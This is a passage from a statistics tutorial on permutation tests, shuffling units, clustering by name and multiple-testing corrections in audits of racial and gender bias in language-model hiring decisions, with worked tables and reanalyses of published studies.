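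The auditor also has to use every relabelling, or draw from all of them with equal probability. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each group into the other so that each new group is an even mixture of the old ones. These shuffles leave out the original labelling and those close to it, which are the ones that reproduce a large observed gap. Hemerik and Goeman warn that the resulting test tends to produce far too many false positives.

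### The test in the running example

For each group, An and colleagues calculate d, the group's acceptance rate minus the overall rate. They then shuffle the labels of all the emails 5,000 times and recalculate the difference, d′, after each shuffle. Their stated p-value is the share of shuffles in which d′ is greater than d. The overall rate stays the same because shuffling moves acceptances between groups without changing their total.

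This formula describes a one-sided test for groups with unusually high acceptance rates. If a group's rate is unusually low, nearly every shuffle gives a greater difference, and the p-value is close to 1. An and colleagues report many groups as significantly below average but do not explain in their description how they tested these groups.

An and colleagues' results for the job of secretary give a clue. GPT-3.5 accepted 629 of the 2,400 applicants, or 26.2%, and they report one significant result, a low rate for White men. One can use the published rates to calculate what each version of the test would give with all possible relabellings instead of a sample.

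| Group | Accepted (of 400) | Gap to overall rate (points) | p-value by the stated formula | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 103 | −0.46 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| White men | 86 | −4.71 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Black women | 113 | +2.04 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Black men | 98 | −1.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Hispanic women | 120 | +3.79 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Hispanic men | 109 | +1.04 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Under the stated formula, Hispanic women would have been significantly above average, and White men would not have been significant. A two-sided test reproduces the published result, in which only White men are significant, so the researchers probably ran a two-sided test and described it incompletely. If they had instead chosen the direction of a one-sided test after seeing whether each group was above or below average, Hispanic women would also have been significant, with a p-value of 0.035. That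 approach would also have doubled the false positive rate to about 10%, because a chance gap in either direction could count as significant at the 5% level.

The formula also has a smaller flaw. It counts only shuffles with a greater difference than the observed one, which leaves out ties. With hundreds of emails per group, this matters little. The one-sided p-value for White men is 0.010 with ties and 0.007 without. With eight decisions, leaving out ties lowers the p-value from 24% to 1.4%, because 16 of the 17 relabellings that put the men ahead by at least 50 points are ties. An auditor who left them out would wrongly conclude that an unbiased model favors men in almost a quarter of all audits in which it accepts four of the eight applications.

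### Why a sampled p-value should never be zero

The number of ways to pick 400 emails out of 2,400 has more than 460 digits, so no auditor can go through the relabellings one by one. The usual solution is to draw m random shuffles and count the number b that are at least as extreme as the real data. The obvious p-value is then b/m, the observed share. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this is slightly too small, and that the correct value is

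p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the real labelling is just one more random labelling, so its gap is counted with the m shuffled gaps, for a total of m + 1. If there are no ties, the real gap is equally likely to have any rank from first to last. It ranks among the top b + 1 exactly when b or fewer of the shuffled gaps exceed it, which happens with probability (b + 1)/(m + 1).

An auditor who uses b/m and a significance threshold α gets a false positive rate of

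(⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1),

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 100 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, the rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. With the 5,000 shuffles that An and colleagues used, it is 5.02%, which is harmless.

Using b/m becomes a problem when a study runs many tests or sets a very strict threshold. The false positive rate can never fall below 1/(m + 1), however small the threshold, because b is sometimes zero by luck. In Phipson and Smyth's example from genetics, a researcher who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each will get about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, since zero is below every threshold. An audit that combines p-values over many roles can have the same problem. An and colleagues use a method based on the product of the p-values, so a single zero would make the combined result significant regardless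 of the other roles. They do not say whether they added the one. If they did not, then with 5,000 shuffles and about 40 independent roles, an unbiased model would produce at least one zero for a given group about 0.8% of the time, which is close to the 1% false positive rate that their stricter threshold is supposed to allow.

Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, call Phipson and Smyth's proof incomplete because it treats shuffled datasets like independent simulations. The shuffles are not independent, since they all contain the same acceptances and rejections. Hemerik and Goeman prove that the formula is still valid if the shuffles come from a complete set of relabellings, and that it stays valid with ties, though ties make the test more conservative. The formula can give a p-value that is slightly too high if the same labelling comes up twice. For two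 groups of five, which have 252 possible relabellings, 100 random shuffles with none as extreme as the real data give 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. In an audit with thousands of decisions, the difference is negligible.

More shuffles make the p-value more reproducible. If the full set of relabellings would give 0.05, an estimate from 5,000 shuffles has a standard error of 0.003, so one run could easily give 0.048 and the next 0.052. An auditor who marks significant results with asterisks should use enough shuffles that the asterisks don't depend on the random seed.

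With yes-or-no decisions, sampling is not even necessary. *Fast permutation tests*, as a 2017 paper on rare genetic variants is titled in part, rests on the observation that relabellings with the same number of acceptances in each group give the same gap, so one only has to count them. If there are N decisions in total, K of them acceptances, the share of relabellings that give a group of size n exactly k acceptances is

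C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For two groups, adding up these shares for all gaps at least as large as the observed one gives Fisher's exact test. The p-values in the table for the role of secretary come from this formula.

### Different distributions with the same average

An and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the group has the same acceptance rate as the whole population. Statisticians call this a weak null hypothesis because it requires only the averages to be equal, while the sharp null hypothesis requires the entire distributions to be equal. The permutation test's guarantee covers the sharp hypothesis, but auditors usually want to draw conclusions about averages.

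The difference between the weak and sharp hypotheses matters for a model that gives scores. Suppose it gives every man about 60 points out of 100, while half the women get 40 and the other half get 80. The weak hypothesis is true because the averages are equal, but the sharp hypothesis is false because the name affects the scores. If a permutation test of the gap in average scores is significant here, the auditor is likely to conclude wrongly that the model gives one gender lower scores on average.

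DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, show why this can happen, using two groups with normally distributed scores, equal averages and different variances. Let the groups have sizes n₁ and n₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². The true variance of the gap between their average scores is

σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂.

Shuffling mixes the two groups, so each shuffled group has roughly the variance of the pool. After some algebra, the variance of the shuffled gaps comes to about

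σ₁²/n₂ + σ₂²/n₁.

The group sizes are swapped between the two expressions. The expressions agree if the groups have equal sizes or equal variances, but otherwise the shuffled gaps have the wrong spread.

As an invented example, suppose the scores of 100 women have a standard deviation of 20 and those of 900 men have a standard deviation of 5. The gap between their averages has a true standard error of 2.0 points, but the shuffled gaps have a typical size of only 0.8. Gaps that easily arise by chance therefore look extreme, and a test at the 5% level finds a significant difference about 42% of the time even though the true averages are equal. If the men's standard deviation is 20 and the women's is 5, the true standard error is 0.8 and the shuffled gaps have a typical size of 2.0. The test then detects a real difference of 2 points only about 1% of the time, compared with about two thirds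 of the time for a test that uses the correct standard error. More data does not correct the false positive rate if the proportions of women and men stay the same.

An audit with groups of equal size can have this problem too. If the auditor compares one of six equal groups with the other five combined, the second sample is five times as large as the first. If the single group's scores have twice the standard deviation of the others', the false positive rate is about 20%.

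The test can even find a significant gap in the wrong direction. If it rejects 42% of the time when the averages are equal, it will reject almost as often when women are slightly ahead, and in nearly half of those rejections the sample will show men ahead. The auditor would then report a significant bias against the group that the model slightly favors. Ritzwoller and colleagues note that one can regard such directional errors as more serious than ordinary false positives.

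### Dividing by the standard error

The remedy is to shuffle a different quantity. Instead of the gap itself, the auditor uses the gap divided by its estimated standard error:

(average of A − average of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores in each group. The auditor recalculates both the gap and the standard error after every shuffle. Statisticians call this studentizing, after "Student", the pen name of the inventor of the t-test.

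In the example with 100 women and 900 men, the standard error is 2.0 for the real gap and 0.8 for the shuffled gaps. Once each gap is divided by its own standard error, both have a typical size of 1 and, in large samples, follow the standard normal distribution, so the auditor can compare them fairly.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, prove that studentizing works for averages, medians and many other measures. The studentized test keeps its exact guarantee if the two distributions are identical. If only the averages are equal, its false positive rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. Studentizing loses almost no statistical power. For medians, the correction is needed even when the groups are the same size. In one of their simulations, two groups of 401 had the same median but differently shaped distributions. An ordinary one-sided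 permutation test at the 5% level rejected 22.6% of the time, and the studentized version rejected 5.7% of the time.

The guarantee for unequal distributions is only approximate, and the test can still reject too often in small samples. With 13 observations in one group and 21 in the other, the studentized median test in the same simulation rejected 12.5% of the time, only slightly less than the ordinary test's 14.1%.

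### Yes-or-no decisions and error rates

This problem does not arise for acceptance rates. If a model accepts each application in a group independently with probability p, then p determines the whole distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p). Two groups with the same acceptance rate therefore have the same distribution, so the weak and sharp hypotheses are equivalent. DiCiccio and colleagues conclude that the ordinary permutation test is valid in this case. An and colleagues therefore did not need to studentize, provided that their emails were independent.

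Error rates are proportions, like acceptance rates, but their denominators change from one shuffle to the next. The false negative rate, for example, is the share of qualified applicants whom the model rejects, so its denominator is the number of qualified applicants in the group. That number can also differ between groups.

DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people. About 80% of the first group and 20% of the second were qualified. The classifier wrongly rejected 10% of the qualified people in both groups, so the true gap in false negative rates was zero, but one rate was estimated from about 160 people and the other from about 40. After shuffling, each group had about 100 qualified people, so both rates were fairly precise and the shuffled gaps were too small, with a typical size of 4.2 percentage points instead of 5.3. At the 5% level, the ordinary permutation test found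 a difference in 12.2% of 10,000 simulations, compared with 4.9% for the studentized test and 10.8% for a basic bootstrap, which resamples people within each group instead of shuffling labels.

An auditor can avoid this problem in a name-based audit by creating the same number of qualified applicants for every group. An and colleagues did this with their "highly qualified" prompts, so each group's rejection rate among those applicants has the same denominator. The problem arises mainly with records of real applicants, where the share of qualified people usually differs between groups.

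Not all software uses a studentized permutation test. DiCiccio and colleagues tested FairTest, an open-source package for detecting bias, which used an ordinary permutation test for the correlation between a protected attribute, such as age, and a model's errors. They generated data in which the two were uncorrelated but the size of the errors depended on the attribute. At the 5% level, FairTest's test gave a significant result in 75% of cases, compared with 4% for the studentized version.

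### Permutation test or z-test

For yes-or-no decisions in large samples, a permutation test and an ordinary z-test give nearly the same answer. The table compares their two-sided p-values for four invented audits. The z-test uses the simplest form of the standard error of a gap, calculated from each group's own acceptance rate.

| Accepted in group A | Accepted in group B | z-test | Permutation test |
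|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 5 of 750 | 0 of 750 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 270 of 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |

The second row shows that the z-test can be inaccurate even with many decisions if acceptances are rare. The test treats the gap as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation with only five acceptances. Under the null hypothesis, each acceptance is about equally likely to fall in either group, so the chance that all five fall in the same one is about 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. Acceptances can easily be this rare in practice. For example, Mistral-7b accepted only 0.27% of the applicants described as "not qualified", or about two of the 750 emails for each group and role.

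Because the permutation test gives fewer false positives than allowed, it also misses more real differences. One compromise is the mid-p-value, which counts ties at half weight. For the eight decisions in the first row, it lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.49 to 0.26. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) compares several such methods and notes that inexact tests often detect more real differences because they don't guarantee that the false positive rate stays within its limit. In larger samples, the best method depends on how far above that limit the user will let the rate go. An auditor whose report could lead to a lawsuit has reason to prefer a test that guarantees the limit.

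The two approaches also converge quickly when outcomes are not yes or no. *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015) reports nearly identical error rates for permutation tests and t-tests (the counterpart of the z-test for comparing averages) with 50 observations per group.

Most of An and colleagues' comparisons involve thousands of emails per group, so a z-test would have given practically the same p-values with much less computation. Shuffling is more useful for quantities whose chance distribution has no simple formula, such as the largest gap among six groups. The auditor can also shuffle whole names instead of single emails when the emails are not independent. But using 5,000 shuffles does not by itself make a result more reliable than a z-test would, because both methods go wrong in the same way if they treat dependent decisions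 as independent.

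## What to shuffle: single decisions, names or matched pairs

The emails in An and colleagues' audit are not independent, because each name appears in many of them. An auditor therefore has to choose whether to shuffle single emails, whole names with all their emails, or the two labels within a matched pair. These shuffles test different hypotheses and can give very different p-values on the same data.

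### One dataset, two p-values

Suppose an auditor tests four men's names and four women's names with 1,000 emails each. The table shows the invented acceptance rates in percent.

| | First name | Second name | Third name | Fourth name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36 | 31 | 29 | 28 | 31 |
| Women | 33 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 27 |

The gap is 4 percentage points. If the auditor shuffles the 8,000 emails individually, the two-sided p-value is 0.00008. If the auditor keeps each name's emails together and shuffles the eight names, 18 of the 70 possible relabellings give a gap of at least 4 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.26.

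Both p-values are correct, but they test different hypotheses. Shuffling emails tests the hypothesis that no name matters. The data clearly contradict it, since the names' rates range from 22% to 36% and chance would typically move a name's rate by only 1.4 points. Shuffling names tests whether the groups differ by more than names ordinarily do. Here they don't, because names of the same gender already differ by up to 11 points. A small p-value from shuffling emails is therefore not enough to support a claim of gender discrimination.

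The number of names limits how small the second p-value can get, however many emails the auditor collects. The minimum is 2/70, or 2.9%, with four names per group and 10% with three.

### The design effect

If every name has m emails, and two emails with the same name have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a group's acceptance rate is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent emails. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. In An and colleagues' largest runs, each name has 2,520 emails. A correlation of only 0.001 then gives a design effect of about 3.5, which makes the standard error 1.9 times as large. For a group in Mistral-7b's 41-role column, it rises from 0.14 to 0.26 points.

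For Mistral-7b, even a correlation of 0.001 means that the names' true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If names differed by that much for reasons unrelated to gender or race, a test that treats emails as independent would find a significant group difference about 30% of the time at the 5% level. With a correlation of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 5 points, it would do so about 70% of the time.

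Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found errors of this size in ordinary tests of language models. In a math test that gives each problem in ten languages, allowing for the shared problems made the standard error 1.9 times as large. In a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for the shared passages made it three times as large. With ten questions per problem, a 1.9-fold increase takes a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same problem, but with 2,520 emails per name, it takes a correlation of only 0.001 between decisions for the same name.

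Collecting more emails for the same names hardly helps. If the correlation is 0.001, unlimited emails for the same 50 names would reduce the standard error from 0.26 points to 0.22. Using 100 names per group with half as many emails each would reduce it to 0.21 with the same total number of emails. GPT-3.5's column has only 64 emails per name, so the same correlation raises its standard error by only 3%.

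Keita and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group and putting none of them on more than 12 résumés, though a first name could recur with different surnames. They also treated the résumé as the unit of analysis, because a model's answers to twelve versions of one résumé are correlated too.

### Which unit did An and colleagues shuffle?

An and colleagues write that they permute "the identity labels of the whole population", which could refer to the labels of emails or of names. Their results for the secretary role don't show which they shuffled, because each name has only eight emails there and both shuffles would give similar p-values.

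Another of their results suggests that they shuffled names rather than single emails. When the prompt calls the applicant "somewhat qualified", Mistral-7b accepts 51.13% of Hispanic women and 48.64% of all applicants, a gap of 2.49 points. Each group has 31,500 emails at this qualification level, so shuffling single emails would typically produce gaps of 0.26 points. The observed gap is nearly ten times as large, yet they don't mark it as significant. They mark Hispanic men's gap of −3.53 points as significant only at the 5% level, and the still larger gaps of White women and White men at the 1% level.

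These markings fit shuffled gaps of typically about 1.5 points. Shuffling whole names would produce gaps of that size if the names' acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 11 or 12 points. The within-name correlation in these emails would then be about 0.05, far more than 0.001. White women's rate, 5.74 points below average, would be unusually low even if names differed this much. This is an inference from asterisks, which a reporting error could also explain.

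An and colleagues combined the p-values from different jobs using a method that assumes the tests are independent, but the same 300 names appear in every job. If some names do better than others in many jobs, the tests are correlated and the combined p-value is too small.

### Are the names a sample?

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for half a century. In 1973 Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of treating the words chosen for a study as if the choice made no difference. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment in which two researchers compare nouns with verbs. Each picks a fixed set of words and recruits participants. Both get significant results, but in opposite directions. Each result can be true of the words tested and still be weak evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

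*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) identifies the same mistake in studies that show participants pictures of particular Black and White people. Recruiting more participants gives a more precise average for each face but adds no new faces. In an audit of a language model, the names correspond to the faces, and extra emails correspond to extra participants.

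The mistake is common. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 of them should have allowed for variation between the pictures, words or other stimuli. They cite earlier work in which ignoring this variation often pushed the false positive rate above 50% under realistic conditions.

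An and colleagues chose the most racially distinctive names, so one can object that their names are not a random sample of any population. If the audit is only about these names, the analysis does not need to account for the sampling of names. Westfall and colleagues accept this exception for experiments whose stimuli cover the whole population of interest.

The objection is valid for a claim about those 300 names, but few readers of an audit want a claim that narrow. For example, Maria is not on the list of Hispanic women's names, so a finding limited to the list would not cover it. A name shuffle also doesn't require random sampling. It requires exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, a name's group carries no information about how the model treats it. The shuffle can't correct for the selection of unusually distinctive names, because it uses only the names on the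 list.

Shuffling names also cannot separate race and gender from other features that differ between the lists. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small models which of two first names fitted a sentence better. Gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by the name's age, its popularity and its racial association. An and colleagues' names for White women range from Sue and Patti to Mckenna and Kaleigh, so age alone could make the acceptance rates of these names differ. If one group's list had older names overall, shuffling names could give a significant result that was due to age rather than race or gender.

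How much outcomes vary between names within a group depends on the decision-maker and the task. For human employers, the variation seems small. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) compared contact rates for the 76 first names from their experiment with large companies. They found no significant differences between names of the same race and gender, and estimated that race and gender explained nearly all the variation.

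Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models judge complete applications for jobs, loans and medical care under 40 names. The differences between names within a group had a standard deviation only 0.004 times that of the outcome. An and colleagues gave their models a name and almost nothing else about the applicant, which may be why names seem to matter much more in their data.

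### Keeping the prompts fixed

Repeating names makes the true chance error larger than an email shuffle suggests, while repeating prompts makes it smaller. In An and colleagues' audit, every name appears in the same templates, so no group can do better by luck because it got easier prompts. An unrestricted email shuffle loses this balance because it may assign more of the "highly qualified" emails to one group and more of the "not qualified" ones to another. It therefore produces larger chance gaps than the real design would.

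The size of this effect follows from Mistral-7b's acceptance rates at the four qualification levels. The rate is 76.6% when the prompt doesn't mention qualifications, and 98.6%, 48.6% and 0.3% from the highest stated level to the lowest. The variances p(1 − p) are 0.179, 0.014, 0.250 and 0.003, which average 0.111. Pooling all the emails gives an acceptance rate of 56% and a variance of 0.246. The variance within levels is therefore only about 45% of the pooled variance. Most of the remaining chance error in an unrestricted shuffle comes from differences between prompts that every group shares.

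A blocked shuffle fixes this by moving labels only among emails with the same qualification level or, better, the same template. Blocking by level alone reduces the standard error by a third. If there were no differences between names within a group, an unrestricted shuffle at the 5% level would give false positives only 0.4% of the time, but it would also have less power. It would detect a gap of 2.5 true standard errors 34% of the time, compared with 71% for the blocked shuffle.

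The two errors can cancel out by accident. In Mistral-7b's 41-role data, they would cancel if the names' true rates had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the names differ more than that, the email shuffle is too lenient, and if they differ less, it is too strict. Shuffling whole names avoids both errors. Each name keeps its own emails, and every name's emails come from the same templates, so differences between templates drop out of the comparison.

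Blocking matters even more when the groups did not get the same prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording the instructions changed the models' ratings, but a flaw in their schedule paired certain names with certain applications, so the applications under Black names were weaker. Under the original wording, these applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those under White names. With one of the new wordings, the models seemed to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower, but the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications. An unrestricted shuffle would have treated the difference between the applications as an effect of the names.

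It is safest to shuffle the labels the same way they were randomly assigned, because they are then exchangeable by design. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, this means swapping the names within each pair of résumés. A name's race and gender associations, such as Latoya's with Black women, are not randomly assigned, so shuffling these labels across names requires assuming that they are exchangeable.

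### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

The smallest possible block is a pair of applications that are identical except for the name. If the model accepts both or rejects both, the pair doesn't show which name it favors. Only discordant pairs, in which it accepts one and rejects the other, count towards the gap.

Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 such pairs. GPT-3.5 made different decisions in 1,396 of them. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap in acceptance rates is

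(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test treats each discordant pair as a coin toss. If the model favors neither race, about 698 of the 1,396 pairs should go each way, with a standard deviation of 19. The observed 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. With b and c as the two counts, the usual formula is

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 = 186,

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The permutation version swaps the two labels in each pair with a probability of one half and recalculates the gap. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results, offers both versions and uses exact probabilities for McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. A very small audit needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level.

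Pairing makes the estimate more precise. The gap has a standard error of 0.155 points with pairs, and would have had one of 0.26 points if the two groups' decisions had come from unrelated applications. Getting the same precision without pairing would take almost three times as many applications.

Gao and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely answer every time. If names had no effect, the two applications in a pair would nearly always get the same answer, so the 1,396 discordant pairs are strong evidence that names affect GPT-3.5's answers. McNemar's test checks only whether these differences favor one race.

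The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job posting appears in four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated a confidence interval that allows for clustering by posting. It runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as the interval from the simple formula, so the shared postings hardly affect the interval.

They did not cluster by name. They drew names at random from published lists with a few dozen first names per race, so each first name recurs in hundreds of pairs. Clustering is unlikely to change the conclusion for GPT-3.5, because the standard error would have to be about seven times as large before the gap lost significance. It could more easily change the conclusion for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a gap of 0.37 points in favor of Black applicants. The confidence interval for that gap comes within 0.01 points of zero, so a slightly larger standard error would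 make it include zero.

### Other ways to allow for repeated names

The simplest alternative to shuffling is to calculate one acceptance rate per name and treat these rates as the data. With 50 names per group, the standard error of the group's rate is the standard deviation of the 50 rates divided by √50. The group then counts as 50 observations, no matter how many emails were used to calculate each rate.

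A cluster bootstrap draws whole names with replacement, recalculates the gap each time, and takes a confidence interval from the spread of the results. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) applied the idea to a search model that scores professional profiles. Crossing 120 name pairs with 33 professions and 14 templates gave 55,440 tests, which Kong warns are not independent samples. Kong therefore resampled name pairs, professions and templates in turn and checked that the main result held each time.

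A mixed model estimates the different sources of variation together:

decision = overall rate + group effect + name effect + template effect + remaining noise.

The group effects are fixed because the auditor wants to know these particular values. The name effects are random because the names stand for a wider set, and the statistical model estimates how much their effects vary. The auditor has to choose which factors to treat as random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random because others would have done equally well, but treats the language model and the temperature as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. In two of the paper's applications, standard errors that ignored such sources of variation were 53% to 70% too small. The resulting confidence intervals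 also become less reliable as the number of items grows, because they shrink while the ignored variation stays the same.

Mixed models can fail when there are few names per group, since every name belongs to only one race and name effects may be hard to separate from group effects. Vohra and Ravikiran had five names for each combination of race and gender. In one analysis, their mixed model attributed so much variation to names that the confidence interval was five times as wide as in an earlier sample with a quarter as much data. They replaced it with a simpler model and clustered the errors by the set of applications that the language model had ranked together.

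An auditor can also leave out one name at a time and recalculate the gap. Removing a name whose rate is 20 points from its group's average moves that average by 0.4 points in a group of 50 and by 5 points in a group of five. Vohra and Ravikiran found that removing any single name shifted their main results by at most 0.02 standard deviations. This check can expose a result that depends on one unusual name, but it doesn't replace a standard error that allows for variation between names.

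Kong also left names out, but did so to predict each name's effect on the search scores from the other 59 names. For one part of the score, race and gender labels predicted the effects better than chance (permutation p = 0.006, or 0.024 after correction for four tests). But short letter sequences from the names predicted them about equally well, so even a significant name-level result may partly reflect spelling.

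### Repeating the same prompt

A single answer to a prompt may not reflect how the model usually responds. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares relying on one answer to the fixed-effect fallacy, because random variation can then look like an effect of the prompt. Keita and colleagues sent a small set of prompts to GPT-4o-mini twice to see how much its answers to the same prompt varied.

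Repetition reduces only this kind of noise. With n names and K answers per name, the variance of a group's acceptance rate is roughly

(variance between names + variance within a name/K)/n.

Once the second term is much smaller than the first, further repetition adds little. Messing similarly found that, on a test of general knowledge, asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for more questions and wordings. By the same logic, once an audit has thousands of emails per name, adding new names is more useful than adding another random seed.

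Miller advises against removing sampling noise by setting the temperature to 0, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model accepts an application 52% of the time under one name and 48% of the time under another. At temperature 0, it would always accept the first and always reject the second, turning a gap of 4 points into one of 100. If the probabilities were 60% and 56%, it would accept both and the gap would disappear. In Miller's example, where probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving to temperature 0 triples the variance between questions. If the answer is a single word and the provider makes the model's probability of "yes" available, the auditor can use that probability instead, which removes the sampling noise without changing the temperature. This would not work for An and colleagues' emails, where the decision can come anywhere in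 the text.

An audit of a hiring tool should use the same temperature the employer uses. If that is 0, some repetition is still useful because, as Vohra and Ravikiran point out, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers.

### Matching the shuffle to the claim

When shuffling, the auditor should hold fixed whatever all the groups share, such as the prompts. The auditor should also keep together all the decisions from each unit the claim generalizes over. If the claim is about names in general, for example, all the decisions for one name should move together.

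| Claim | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| The model's decisions depend on the name | Single decisions, within each prompt |
| The model treats one group's names differently, beyond ordinary variation between names | Whole names, each with all its decisions |
| In these pairs, the model's reactions to names favor one group | The two labels within each pair |

If a claim covers both new names and new job postings, one shuffle is not enough, and the auditor needs either a mixed model with random effects for both or a bootstrap that resamples both.

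## Testing several groups at once

A permutation test with the right shuffle limits the false positive rate for one gap, but auditors rarely test only one. The main table in An and colleagues' study has 48 tests, one for each of six groups in each of eight columns. If none of the models treated any group differently, about 2.4 of these tests (5% of 48) would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

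The table marks 27 results as significant, 25 of them at the 1% level, where chance would produce about 0.5 on average. If the individual p-values are correct, chance can't explain the table as a whole. It could explain some of the 27 results, especially in a column such as Llama2-70b's, where only one group's result is significant.

### Two ways to count false positives

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. If all the null hypotheses are true and the k tests are independent, testing each at level α gives a family-wise error rate of

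1 − (1 − α)^k.

At the 5% level, this is 26% for six tests and 91% for 48.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient measure than the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. If no group differs, every flag is false and the two rates are equal. If some groups differ, the false discovery rate is lower, so a procedure that limits only this rate can flag more groups.

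Kline and colleagues used the false discovery rate to find out which of their 108 companies discriminated against Black applicants. Thirty-one companies had one-sided p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about five. For each company, the researchers calculated a q-value, which estimates the false discovery rate among all companies with p-values at least as small. Twenty-three companies had q-values below 0.05. The largest of these was 0.047, so the list should contain at most about one false discovery (23 × 0.047 = 1.08). Limiting the family-wise error rate instead, by dividing the 5% level by 108, would have left two or three companies.

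For a regulator deciding where to investigate, 23 leads with one likely mistake are far more useful than three leads. The false discovery rate therefore suits a screening audit, where someone checks each flag before acting on it. The family-wise error rate is better if the list will be published as an accusation, because the accuracy of the rest of the list does not help a company that is wrongly named. The false discovery rate is also an average over the list, and the companies closest to the cutoff are the most likely to be mistakes.

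Cherian and Candès (2023) make a similar distinction in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. They limit the false discovery rate when flagging groups that a model may harm, but the family-wise error rate when certifying that a model treats groups adequately, because they consider wrongly certifying a model worse than wrongly flagging a group.

### Three corrections on the same six p-values

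Suppose an audit compares six equally sized groups with the overall average and finds the gaps below, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The last three columns show corrected p-values, and a group's gap is significant if its corrected p-value is at most 0.05.

| Group | Gap (points) | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.8 | 0.0051 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
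| B | +2.6 | 0.0093 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
| C | −2.3 | 0.0214 | 0.13 | 0.086 | 0.042 |
| D | −2.2 | 0.0278 | 0.17 | 0.086 | 0.042 |
| E | −1.3 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| F | +0.4 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Four groups are significant before correction. The Bonferroni correction leaves one, Holm's procedure two and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure all four.

In the **Bonferroni correction**, the auditor multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, here six, and caps each result at 1. This is the same as testing each group at 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the six separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent.

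**Holm.** The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Group B passes because 0.0093 is below 0.01. Group C fails because 0.0214 is above 0.0125, so D fails too.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that this procedure limits the family-wise error rate whichever of the null hypotheses are true. Suppose three are true. When the procedure first rejects one of them, at least three hypotheses remain, so the p-value must be at or below 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three yields such a p-value is at most 5%. Holm's procedure flags every group that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, and Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call it "uniformly better". An auditor has little reason to prefer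 Bonferroni, except that it is simpler to calculate.

The **Benjamini-Hochberg** procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5%. The auditor sorts the six p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a threshold of 0.05 × i/6. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and flags its group, along with every group earlier in the order. Here that p-value is group D's, which is fourth at 0.0278 and below its threshold of 0.0333, so the auditor flags groups A to D.

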